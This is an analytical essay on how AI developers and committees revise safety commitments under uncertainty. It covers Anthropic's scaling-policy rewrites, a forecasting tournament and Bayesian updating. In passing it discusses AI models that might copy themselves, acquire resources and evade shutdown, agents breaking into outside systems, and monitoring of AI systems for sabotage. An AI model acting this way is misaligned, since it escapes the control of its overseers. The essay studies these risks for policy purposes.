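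The delay weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If an old model gave novices a lot of help, its more capable successor probably would too. But if the old model gave them little help, nobody can conclude much about the successor, so a slow trial can hardly ever rule out a danger.

Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". It added safeguards anyway when it couldn't show that a model was safe. Governments and rivals were waiting for someone to show that a model was dangerous. They could reply that nobody had, and Anthropic admits that its own uncertainty made for a weak case.

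Parties to an agreement could specify before the tests begin what happens if the results are inconclusive. For example, the safeguards might apply unless testers can rule out serious help to a novice. Sceptics would find that harder to sign than an ordinary if-then commitment, because they might have to pay for safeguards against a danger that never becomes real.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite.

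| | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Dropped | The implied promise to pause if safeguards fell short; a commitment to stronger security against theft by states, which became a recommendation to the whole industry; safety levels for models two steps ahead; a threshold for models that can do the job of an entry-level researcher |
| Kept | All safeguards already in place; an officer responsible for the policy; an anonymous channel for staff to report violations; a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures |
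| Added | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some unreleased models; a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals; outside review of some reports; promises that depend on what competitors do |

Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. If it stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of development. So Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

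The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and keeps this structure. Anthropic still promises to delay only models that cross a threshold for automating research, and only in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protection is worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, though Anthropic may still choose to pause.

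### Are promises worth making if a company can withdraw them?

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that a rigid promise helps only if the people making it foresee the future well enough to promise the right thing. Many people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached its higher thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought models could well reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or releasing models only in very limited settings. He thought a pause by one company would achieve little while others carried on. Because the evidence of danger was ambiguous, people might also have dismissed a pause as a false alarm.

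Karnofsky also thinks rigid promises distort a company's work before the company has to keep them. Preparing for level 3 drew attention to the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and he worries that more ordinary security work suffered. Such promises also discourage honesty, because if declaring a threshold crossed could stop the company's work, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model is still just below it.

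Critics answer that a promise matters only when keeping it hurts the company, so a promise the company will drop at that point tells outsiders very little about what it will do. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic lost some people's trust when it made the change, because it had let them believe the promise was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, though he says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies.

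Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release won't get the same attention. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises and use Anthropic as an excuse.

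Williams and Freund became more positive on closer study, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but that would have given it a motive to claim that its models added little risk. They thought it better to drop the promise openly. They still wanted more firm commitments that Anthropic could keep, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. They also pointed out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

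The critics' argument holds for the pause but not for the whole policy. Anthropic built the level 3 safeguards because it had promised to, and it kept them when it rewrote everything else. It dropped the promises it thought were too burdensome to keep alone. Other parties can probably rely on a company's voluntary promise, generally until the company thinks keeping it alone is too burdensome.

### How fast is twice as fast?

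The new policy soon faced a test over its threshold for AI that automates AI research. The policy includes this threshold because dangers of every other kind might develop very quickly once AI can do that work. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be the reason that progress has doubled in speed.

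Anthropic has had trouble defining that doubling. In version 3.0, it described compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, it clarified that it meant the first.

The two readings differ greatly. In an example from the policy, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the speed means fitting two years' gains into one year, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

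Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, the required increase in labour is the square of the increase in the speed of algorithmic progress, so tripling that speed, as in this example, would take 3² = 9 times as much labour. The same phrase could therefore describe researchers who had become twice as productive or about nine times as productive.

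Version 3.4 changed the definition again. The threshold would no longer be met if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slowed so much that the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and progress at a constant pace might just continue at that pace. The argument is reasonable, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach, only four months before the company declared it met.

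In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI research had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%, so a yes-or-no trigger was a poor way to express what the researchers knew.

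Outsiders know even less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

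On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. Zinner points out that acting on expectations has an advantage, because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time test scores show it. But other people can't check a forecast that the company keeps to itself, as they can a test score.

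Meeting the threshold doesn't halt any of Anthropic's work. The company plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and tests of whether its models have dangerous tendencies. It has made real progress on some of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Its goal was for the system to match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Much stronger protection at this threshold, including against state-backed thieves and Anthropic's own chief executive, is still only something Anthropic recommends for the industry.

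This episode partly supports Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Anthropic declared a threshold met based on forecasts, before it was sure about any existing model, and it might have hesitated if the declaration had meant a pause. However, the declaration was easier to make because it committed the company to less. A group choosing a trigger faces the same trade-off. The more a company must give up when a trigger is met, the more carefully someone outside the company has to measure whether it has been met.

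### Have we already passed the old tripwires?

Some critics make a broader argument, which they call "retroactive if-then commitments". They argue that AI has already passed many of the warning signs that people would have named some years ago as reasons to stop or slow down, without the response those people would have promised. For instance, many people in 2023 would probably have named an AI company's agents breaking into other organisations' computers as one of these signs.

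According to its own records, Anthropic removed two thresholds before they could have much effect. The first version of its policy had a trigger for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing instead of automatic safeguards, because it had decided that the degree of ability it first had in mind didn't justify level 3 safeguards.

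The other was the threshold for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. Crossing it required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold. Anthropic published a report on that model's sabotage risk, which gave the public much of the analysis, but the company was no longer required to produce it.

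The argument is weaker as proof that the original thresholds were right. People often choose a threshold because it sounds alarming, without working out how crossing it would lead to harm. They may then learn that a model can cross it and still be fairly harmless, as happened with many older tests of machine intelligence. But such learning is hard to distinguish from getting used to the danger, especially when the company that wants to continue also reinterprets the threshold. If the people who set a threshold write down the harm they fear and the steps that lead to it, others can later check whether the reasoning failed or the company merely lost interest in it.

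### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies have also changed what they watch for. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability and left the problem to its other policies. That September, Google DeepMind, which had similar models, moved in the opposite direction by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is almost the same hazard.

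The companies' policies on competition became more alike. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite therefore made explicit a condition that its main rivals had already attached to their own promises.

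### Four causes that need different remedies

Anthropic's difficulties had at least four causes, and a remedy for one may not address the others. This evidence is not enough to conclude that triggers don't work.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor measurement | Tests couldn't settle whether models had passed the biological threshold | Better tests, and a rule for inconclusive results |
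| Wrong threshold | The self-copying trigger called for safeguards that Anthropic later judged unnecessary | A written link between each threshold and a specific harm |
| Missing political support | Governments did not take up the safeguards that one company couldn't provide | Commitments by governments, made before the threshold is near |
| Competitive pressure | Anthropic was unwilling to stop while rivals continued | The same duties for every leading developer |

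Measurement problems appeared early. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale between a tested model and the danger point. The company couldn't estimate such a margin with confidence, so it dropped the number in 2024. It also began testing every six months instead of every three, because frequent deadlines had left its teams less time to improve the tests. The change probably made sense for the quality of each result, but it reduced the warning that any trigger could give.

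The political failure is especially relevant to a consensus that has to survive wrong predictions, because Anthropic's commitments needed no dates but still relied on a political forecast. The company expected the higher safety levels to be too hard to reach alone and hoped that, by the time models required them, the world would see the danger and governments would help. In 2026 it reported that government action had been slow and that safety had made little headway in US federal policy. It also cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The safeguards Anthropic had promised to put in place once models reached a trigger therefore depended on governments that had never signed the commitment.

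Competition would have remained a problem even with perfect tests. If a trial had proved that a new model could help novices make biological weapons, Anthropic would have had much better evidence to show governments, but a rival could still have released a similar model the next month. Companies that openly want to slow down also face this pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

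A law that applied to every leading developer would remove much of that pressure, and it could also specify who has to prove what when test results are ambiguous. But it would not correct a badly chosen threshold. If legislators had copied Anthropic's 2023 trigger for self-copying models, every developer might now be paying for safeguards that Anthropic itself considers unnecessary, and changing the rule would require new legislation rather than a revised company policy.

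## Deciding how far new evidence should change the consensus

Legislators and companies that can revise a safeguard need a way to judge when new evidence justifies doing so. They have to decide how much to change their beliefs and then, separately, whether to change the agreed action. Often they should change their beliefs a good deal but keep the action as it is.

The hospitals' choice between measures shows why. They could buy a specific safeguard against an AI-assisted ransom attack (option B) or a general capacity to detect and respond to trouble (option C). Let *q* again be the probability that the hazard is of the foreseen kind. For simplicity, suppose everyone now expects the hazard to come early, which rules out option A, the slowly built version of the safeguard. C then has the lower expected loss if *q* is below 2/3, and B does if *q* is above it.

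### Updating in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A *q* of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a *q* of 2/3 gives odds of 2. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule combines them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a public institute tests an AI agent on a copy of a hospital network, and the agent breaks in. If that result is 1.5 times as likely when the hazard is of the foreseen kind as when it isn't, the odds that the hazard is of that kind rise from 1 to 1.5, and the probability, *q*, rises from 0.5 to 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6.

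| Evidence, starting from *q* = 0.5 | New odds | New *q* | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | C, as before |
| Likelihood ratio of 3 | 3 | 0.75 | B |
| The 1.5 evidence, counted twice by mistake | 2.25 | 0.69 | B, wrongly |

People who agree about the strength of the evidence can still vote differently. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a doctor who started at 60% moves to 82% and should now prefer B. A doctor who started at 10% moves to 25% and should still prefer C.

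The threshold also rises if changing course is expensive. If the hospitals have already begun work on C and would have to pay £5 million to switch, switching to B is worthwhile only when *q* is above about 0.73. Evidence that would have justified choosing B at the start may therefore be too weak to justify switching to it now.

### Counting one test twice

The mistake in the table's last row is easy to make. After the institute publishes its result, a newspaper and a consultancy each write it up, and the committee receives what look like two separate reports of a break-in. It multiplies by 1.5 twice and switches to B. The correct value of *q* is 0.6, at which B's expected loss is £52 million and C's is £47 million, so the mistake costs the hospitals £5 million on average.

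Two independent tests with the same results would have justified the switch. The committee therefore has to estimate how much more probable each new report is under one hypothesis than the other, *given the reports it already has*. If the consultancy only repeated the institute's result, it would have done so under either hypothesis, so this ratio is 1. If a second institute ran its own test on the same copy of the network, the ratio is probably between 1 and 1.5, because a flaw in that copy would affect both tests.

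AI forecasting offers many chances to make this error. People often cite the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies invest in AI each year as confirmation of predictions that AI will become very capable. Sarma and colleagues point out that the same companies make those predictions, and that a company may also invest because it fears a rival will build such AI first. Forecasts can also overlap with other evidence. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project built its original forecasting model on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. A committee that adjusted its beliefs for a new METR measurement, and then again for a forecast derived from it, would be counting the same measurement twice.

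### Which evidence is worth buying?

A study has value for a decision only if one of its possible results would change that decision. Decision theorists call the expected improvement in the decision the value of information.

Suppose a study would give an alarming result with a probability of 60% if the hazard is of the foreseen kind and 20% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of an alarming result is 3, and with *q* at 0.5 the probability of getting one is 40%. After an alarming result, the hospitals would switch to B and lose £40 million on average, instead of £46.25 million with C. After a reassuring result, *q* would fall to 1/3 and they would keep C, as they would have without the study.

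value of the study = 0.4 × £6.25 million = £2.5 million

The hospitals should pay up to that amount. Even a perfect study, which showed for certain what kind of hazard was coming, would be worth only £12.5 million.

If an alarming result had a probability of 60% under one hypothesis and 40% under the other, its likelihood ratio would be 1.5. One such study would be worth nothing by itself, because the hospitals would choose C whatever the result. Two independent studies would be worth £0.5 million together, because two alarming results would take *q* to 0.69. A committee that rejects weak studies one at a time can therefore miss evidence that would be useful in combination.

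Now suppose the stronger study takes nine months, and the testers must choose one AI model at the start. By the end, attackers have newer models. The old one is less capable of attacking, so it might break in with a probability of only 15% if the hazard is of the foreseen kind and 5% if it isn't. A break-in still has a likelihood ratio of 3, but its overall probability is only 10%, and the value of the study falls to about £0.6 million. A failed attempt lowers *q* only from 0.50 to 0.47, because a newer model might have succeeded.

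Waiting for the result can also be expensive. If staying unprotected cost the hospitals £300,000 a month, a nine-month wait would cost them £2.7 million, more than the study was worth even when its model was new. They would do better to start on C at once and run the study alongside it. The same applies to the laboratory trial on biological weapons that Anthropic supported. Such a trial can help improve quicker tests, but a company shouldn't delay the next model's safeguards until it finishes.

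### Opponents who looked for decisive evidence

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration in which experts who disagreed about AI risk worked together to try to identify evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were much more concerned. They came mostly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and from the effective altruism community. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction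 or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Little of this movement came from the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI risk. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

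Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned around eleven of the most promising into precise questions, 33 in all, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each, and about an hour on each of four questions chosen for closer work. They estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be after a "yes". The organisers could then calculate the chance of catastrophe after a "no", because the two cases have to average out to the person's present estimate:

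present estimate = P(yes) × estimate after yes + P(no) × estimate after no

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off. The table shows the pair of opponents for whom this crux had the median effect, using the aliases the organisers gave them.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
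|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael would disagree more after a "yes" and less after a "no", which both thought more likely. The organisers combined the pair's forecasts to get a 22% chance of a "yes". Weighting the two outcomes by that chance gives an average gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure of disagreement and put the reduction at 5.35%.

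Arithmetic limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind, so we can't conclude that the participants were stubborn. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to later raising it to 1% or higher, because that chance alone would put the current estimate above 0.1%.

But the two groups also trusted different people. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people who already agreed with it would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to this question would probably widen the gap between the groups.

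### Changing a belief without changing a decision

Rosenberg and colleagues also use the term "value of information", but to mean how much a person expects an answer to change their belief. That can be very different from the answer's value for a decision. If a safeguard is worth buying when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, a concerned participant whose estimate fell from 25% to 6% would still buy it, despite the large change in belief. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise only from 0.1% to 1%, but that would bring it to the threshold. If AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3%, and they would buy the safeguard.

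So a committee that wants agreement on this safeguard should look for evidence that would move the sceptics by about one percentage point. It doesn't need to close the full gap of more than twenty points. Some sceptics may agree without any shift. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

The groups also agreed more on whether AI would do great harm than on when. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. Part of their apparent disagreement about the hazard is therefore about timing, and measures that still work when the predicted timing is wrong can serve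 both groups.

### What later results have settled

Most of the crux questions won't have an answer until 2030. The Hugging Face break-in looks relevant to the best of these questions, because agents entered a real outside system without permission. But breaking in meets only part of that question's criteria, so a committee shouldn't score it as a "yes".

We probably can't conclude much about catastrophe from AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 either. In ten-minute forecasts in 2023, participants estimated how likely they would think catastrophe was if AI solved novel mathematical problems. The median estimate was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned participants, and neither median would have changed much.

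The proofs do help decide who was right about the pace of progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey in which 277 experts and other participants estimated how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put this at 81% by 2040, and another quarter at 30%. AI helped prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Such a result was 81 ÷ 30 = 2.7 times as probable under the higher forecast as under the lower one. Someone who had given the two forecasts equal weight should now put 73% on the higher one, and perhaps more, because the proof came 14 years before the deadline.

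Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had an answer so far. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The experts' higher expectations of progress made them more accurate on that question but less accurate on technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air, where both groups expected far too much. Overall, the groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risk.

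When an argument fails to persuade people with a good record of prediction, that is some evidence against it. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration, called this an extremely strong signal that the argument isn't good enough, which is a common view. The tournament suggests that the signal is weaker than the reader thought, because a good short-term record hasn't so far shown who is right about distant dangers.

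The Forecasting Research Institute has set up a standing panel, which makes it easier to see how the same people respond to events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first surveys and wrote down their reasons. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. The scale is coarse, since only one level separates credit cards from electricity. Still, a committee that waits for events to bring all the experts into agreement will probably wait a long time.

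### How one event can point both ways

Participants in the adversarial collaboration also considered what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups were divided. Some participants thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerously powerful AI had arrived.

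Both sides can be rational. In the invented example below, Ann and Ben agree exactly on how probable the growth would be in each of three possible worlds, and both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

| World | Chance of the growth in this world | Ann, before and after | Ben, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No powerful AI | 0% | 90% → 0% | 10% → 0% |
| Powerful AI under control | 80% | 7% → 82% | 50% → 71% |
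| Powerful AI out of control | 40% | 3% → 18% | 40% → 29% |

The evidence has brought Ann's and Ben's estimates of danger much closer, from 37 points apart to about 11. Ann had doubted that powerful AI would come at all, and her estimate rose mainly because it now exists. Ben's fell because he already expected powerful AI, and the main news for him is that people seem to be controlling it. If a committee asked them only whether the growth was good or bad news, they would appear to disagree about the evidence.

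People may also have different events in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture it defying powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless glitch that technically meets the definition. A more precise question reduces this problem. A new law can also both reduce danger and be a sign of it. Compulsory testing might make AI safer, but legislators might have required it only because something alarming had happened.

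Some evidence shouldn't change anyone's view. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, yet economic statistics showed little effect from AI in the years that followed. Sarma and colleagues observe that this fits both slow adoption and the early stage of a transformation like electricity's. If the observation is about equally probable under both views, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however often each side cites it.

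### When the predicted disaster doesn't happen

Suppose a committee warns of attacks on hospitals, and years pass without one. Sceptics will call the warning a false alarm, and the people who built the defences will say that the defences worked. The attacks may also come later than expected.

A quiet period is stronger evidence against a prediction of harm when the prediction made harm more likely during that period. Suppose one group expects each unprotected hospital to face a 10% chance of a successful attack every year, and another group expects no attacks. Someone who gives the groups equal weight should lower the probability that the first group is right from 50% to 47% after one quiet year at an unprotected hospital, and to 26% after ten. If the hospital has a safeguard that stops nine attacks in ten, the first group expects only a 1% chance of a successful attack each year. Ten quiet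 years then lower the probability only to 47%, about the same as one quiet year without the safeguard.

To tell the explanations apart, the committee needs evidence other than the absence of disaster.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | Records of attacks that the safeguard stopped; successful attacks on similar hospitals without it | Keep the safeguard |
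| Delayed | Tests in which AI agents are getting closer to the necessary ability | Keep preparing, and revise the date |
| Never likely | No attempts anywhere, even on unprotected hospitals, long after agents gained the ability | Spend the money on something else |

One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration mentioned the year 2000 computer bug as a case of doom scenarios that had little to do with reality. Organisations had spent years repairing their software beforehand, so the lack of a disaster doesn't by itself show that the repairs were unnecessary. A comparison of similar organisations that did and didn't make repairs would be better evidence.

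This is easier to sort out with advance planning. A hospital group could keep records of blocked attacks from the day it installs a safeguard, and introduce the safeguard at some sites before others. If it starts keeping records only when the safeguard's budget is challenged, it will have no earlier records for comparison.

### A surprise outside every hypothesis

Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses that somebody has listed. A hypothesis with odds of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero. The hospitals partly avoid this problem by reserving a probability of 1 − *q* for hazards that nobody foresaw. If an AI agent then deletes patient records to free up storage, they can count the event as one of these hazards. But they can't calculate a proper likelihood ratio, because nobody had worked out how probable that event was under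 the hypothesis of an unforeseen hazard.

Comparing only the views on the list can also be misleading. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold medal less than one chance in ten, so both groups were probably missing something about AI progress. The experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters', so the medal can seem to vindicate the experts if the committee compares only those two forecasts. When events that every member thought improbable keep happening, the committee should look for a new explanation before it reweights the existing views again.

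The new explanation will fit the surprise well because somebody devised it for that purpose, so the fit alone is weak support. The committee can add it to the list with a modest probability and then see whether it predicts something that hasn't happened yet. The surprise is also a reason to lower *q* for the next hazard, since it shows that the list was less complete than people thought. For the hospitals, a lower *q* strengthens the case for C.

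### When someone moves a threshold after reaching it

Suppose the hospitals had agreed to switch to B once an agent broke into the test network. An agent then breaks in, but a member who dislikes B proposes waiting until an agent can do it in under an hour. The member may be right, as Anthropic may have been about its threshold for self-copying models, or may only find switching to B inconvenient.

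The committee can ask whether the argument for moving the threshold relies on anything learned since it was set. If the member argues only that an hour is a more sensible limit, that was equally true at the start, and the switch should go ahead. If the testers discover that the agent got in only because somebody had left a password in a file, that is new evidence, and the committee can estimate a likelihood ratio for it as usual. The committee can also ask what discovery would have led the same member to propose a *lower* threshold, because a member who can't think of one probably isn't responding to evidence.

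Correcting a bad test is different from moving a threshold to suit the result. In the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post presenting its expert panel, a reader thanked the institute for revising its report after critics found an error in how it had framed one question. That question asked panellists to predict one another's answers. The objection to the framing would have been just as valid if the panel had given the opposite answers, whereas an objection that people raise only when they dislike the answer deserves more suspicion.

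The committee still has to act while its members argue. It could take the original action if that action is reversible, and apply any new threshold only to the next AI model. That way, nobody can delay the action just by reopening the question.

### Writing down the tests in advance

Most of these problems are easier to handle if the members record what would count as evidence before they see it. Otherwise each member can decide how strong a result is after learning whom it helps. The record below is an invented example of what the hospitals might agree on.

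| Entry | What the hospitals write | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | *q* = 0.5, with members ranging from 0.1 to 0.6 | Members claiming that they had expected the result all along |
| Observation | By December, an agent breaks into the institute's test network without help in at least three of ten attempts | Members picturing different events |
| Probability of the observation | 60% if the hazard is of the foreseen kind, 20% if it isn't | Choosing the strength of the evidence afterwards |
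| Source | The institute's own records, however many reports quote them | Counting one test twice |
| Meaning of a negative result | A likelihood ratio of 0.5, which takes *q* to 1/3 | Ignoring a warning that didn't come true |
| Action | Switch from C to B if *q* passes 2/3 | Debating beliefs that don't affect the choice |
| Surprise | Revise the list of hazards if something happens that every member had given less than a 10% chance | Forcing a new event into an old category |

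Members who disagree about the probabilities can each record their own. The committee can check these against the averaging formula from the adversarial collaboration. For example, someone who now puts *q* at 0.5 can't expect both possible results to raise it. Rosenberg and colleagues had to discard 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were incoherent.

Written tests can still be wrong, because people are not very good at predicting how they will respond to new evidence. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two escalating AI disasters, their median answer was that such events would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's work on a similar question, the median answer was 17%, which was below their starting estimate. Most had also not expected new AI policies to change their estimates much, yet within weeks some had lowered their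 estimates because of new policies.

The hospitals should therefore spend more than ten minutes on each of their most important tests and let members revise a recorded ratio if they explain why in writing. The committee can then publish both results. If the recorded ratio gives a *q* of 0.75 and a member's revised ratio gives 0.6, everyone can see that the choice between B and C depends on whether they accept that member's explanation.

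## Who reviews the consensus, when, and by what rules

The hospitals' written tests will do little good unless somebody reads the results and has the authority to act on them. The hospitals also have to decide who can call a meeting, how many of them must agree to a change, and what happens if they can't agree. They should decide this before anyone knows whom the rules will favour.

| Question | Possible answers | What can go wrong |
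|---|---|---|
| When does a review take place? | On fixed dates, or after certain events | The next date may be months after a surprise, and members may dispute whether an event counts |
| Who can call an extra review? | Any member, a group of members, or independent scientists | One member can waste everyone's time, and a group may prefer not to hear bad news |
| What majority can change the text? | Everyone, two-thirds, or more than half | One member can block a change, or a narrow majority can reverse it a year later |
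| Is tightening easier than loosening? | Yes, no, or only for steps that nobody can undo | Rules pile up, or members drop a safeguard too soon |
| Do rules lapse unless members renew them? | Yes or no | A deadlock ends a useful rule or preserves a useless one |
| What happens to old versions? | Members delete them, or publish them with the reasons for each change | Nobody can tell what changed or why |

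Rules often make it easier to tighten safeguards than to loosen them because a missing safeguard can do more harm than an unnecessary one. Suppose that dropping a safeguard too early does nine times as much harm as keeping it too long, and let *r* be the probability that the hospitals no longer need it. They should drop it only when *r* × 1 is greater than (1 − *r*) × 9, which means *r* must be above 90%. Setting a larger majority for loosening is a crude way to require that extra confidence.

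Requiring more than a simple majority to abolish a rule also keeps it from being repeatedly introduced and abolished. If 20 hospitals decide everything by simple majority, they can introduce a safeguard by 11 votes to 9 and abolish it a year later because two of them changed their minds. If abolition takes 14 votes, the safeguard stays. But members who expect a safeguard to be permanent have a reason to vote against introducing it. The hospitals could let a simple majority introduce a safeguard for a year and require two-thirds to keep it after that.

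Requiring a larger majority makes most sense for steps that can't be undone, such as releasing a model for download, because whether a change is reversible matters more than whether it tightens or loosens the rules.

### Tightening the Montreal Protocol

Governments have used such rules to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed them to research and left binding limits to later protocols, as Finke explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The table gives the limits for industrialised countries, apart from some essential uses. Developing countries had about ten years longer to meet them.

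| Chemical | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | Freeze at 1986 levels, then cut by 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998 | Cut by 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997; end by 2000 | Cut by 75% by 1994; end by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | Cut by 50% by 1995; end by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |

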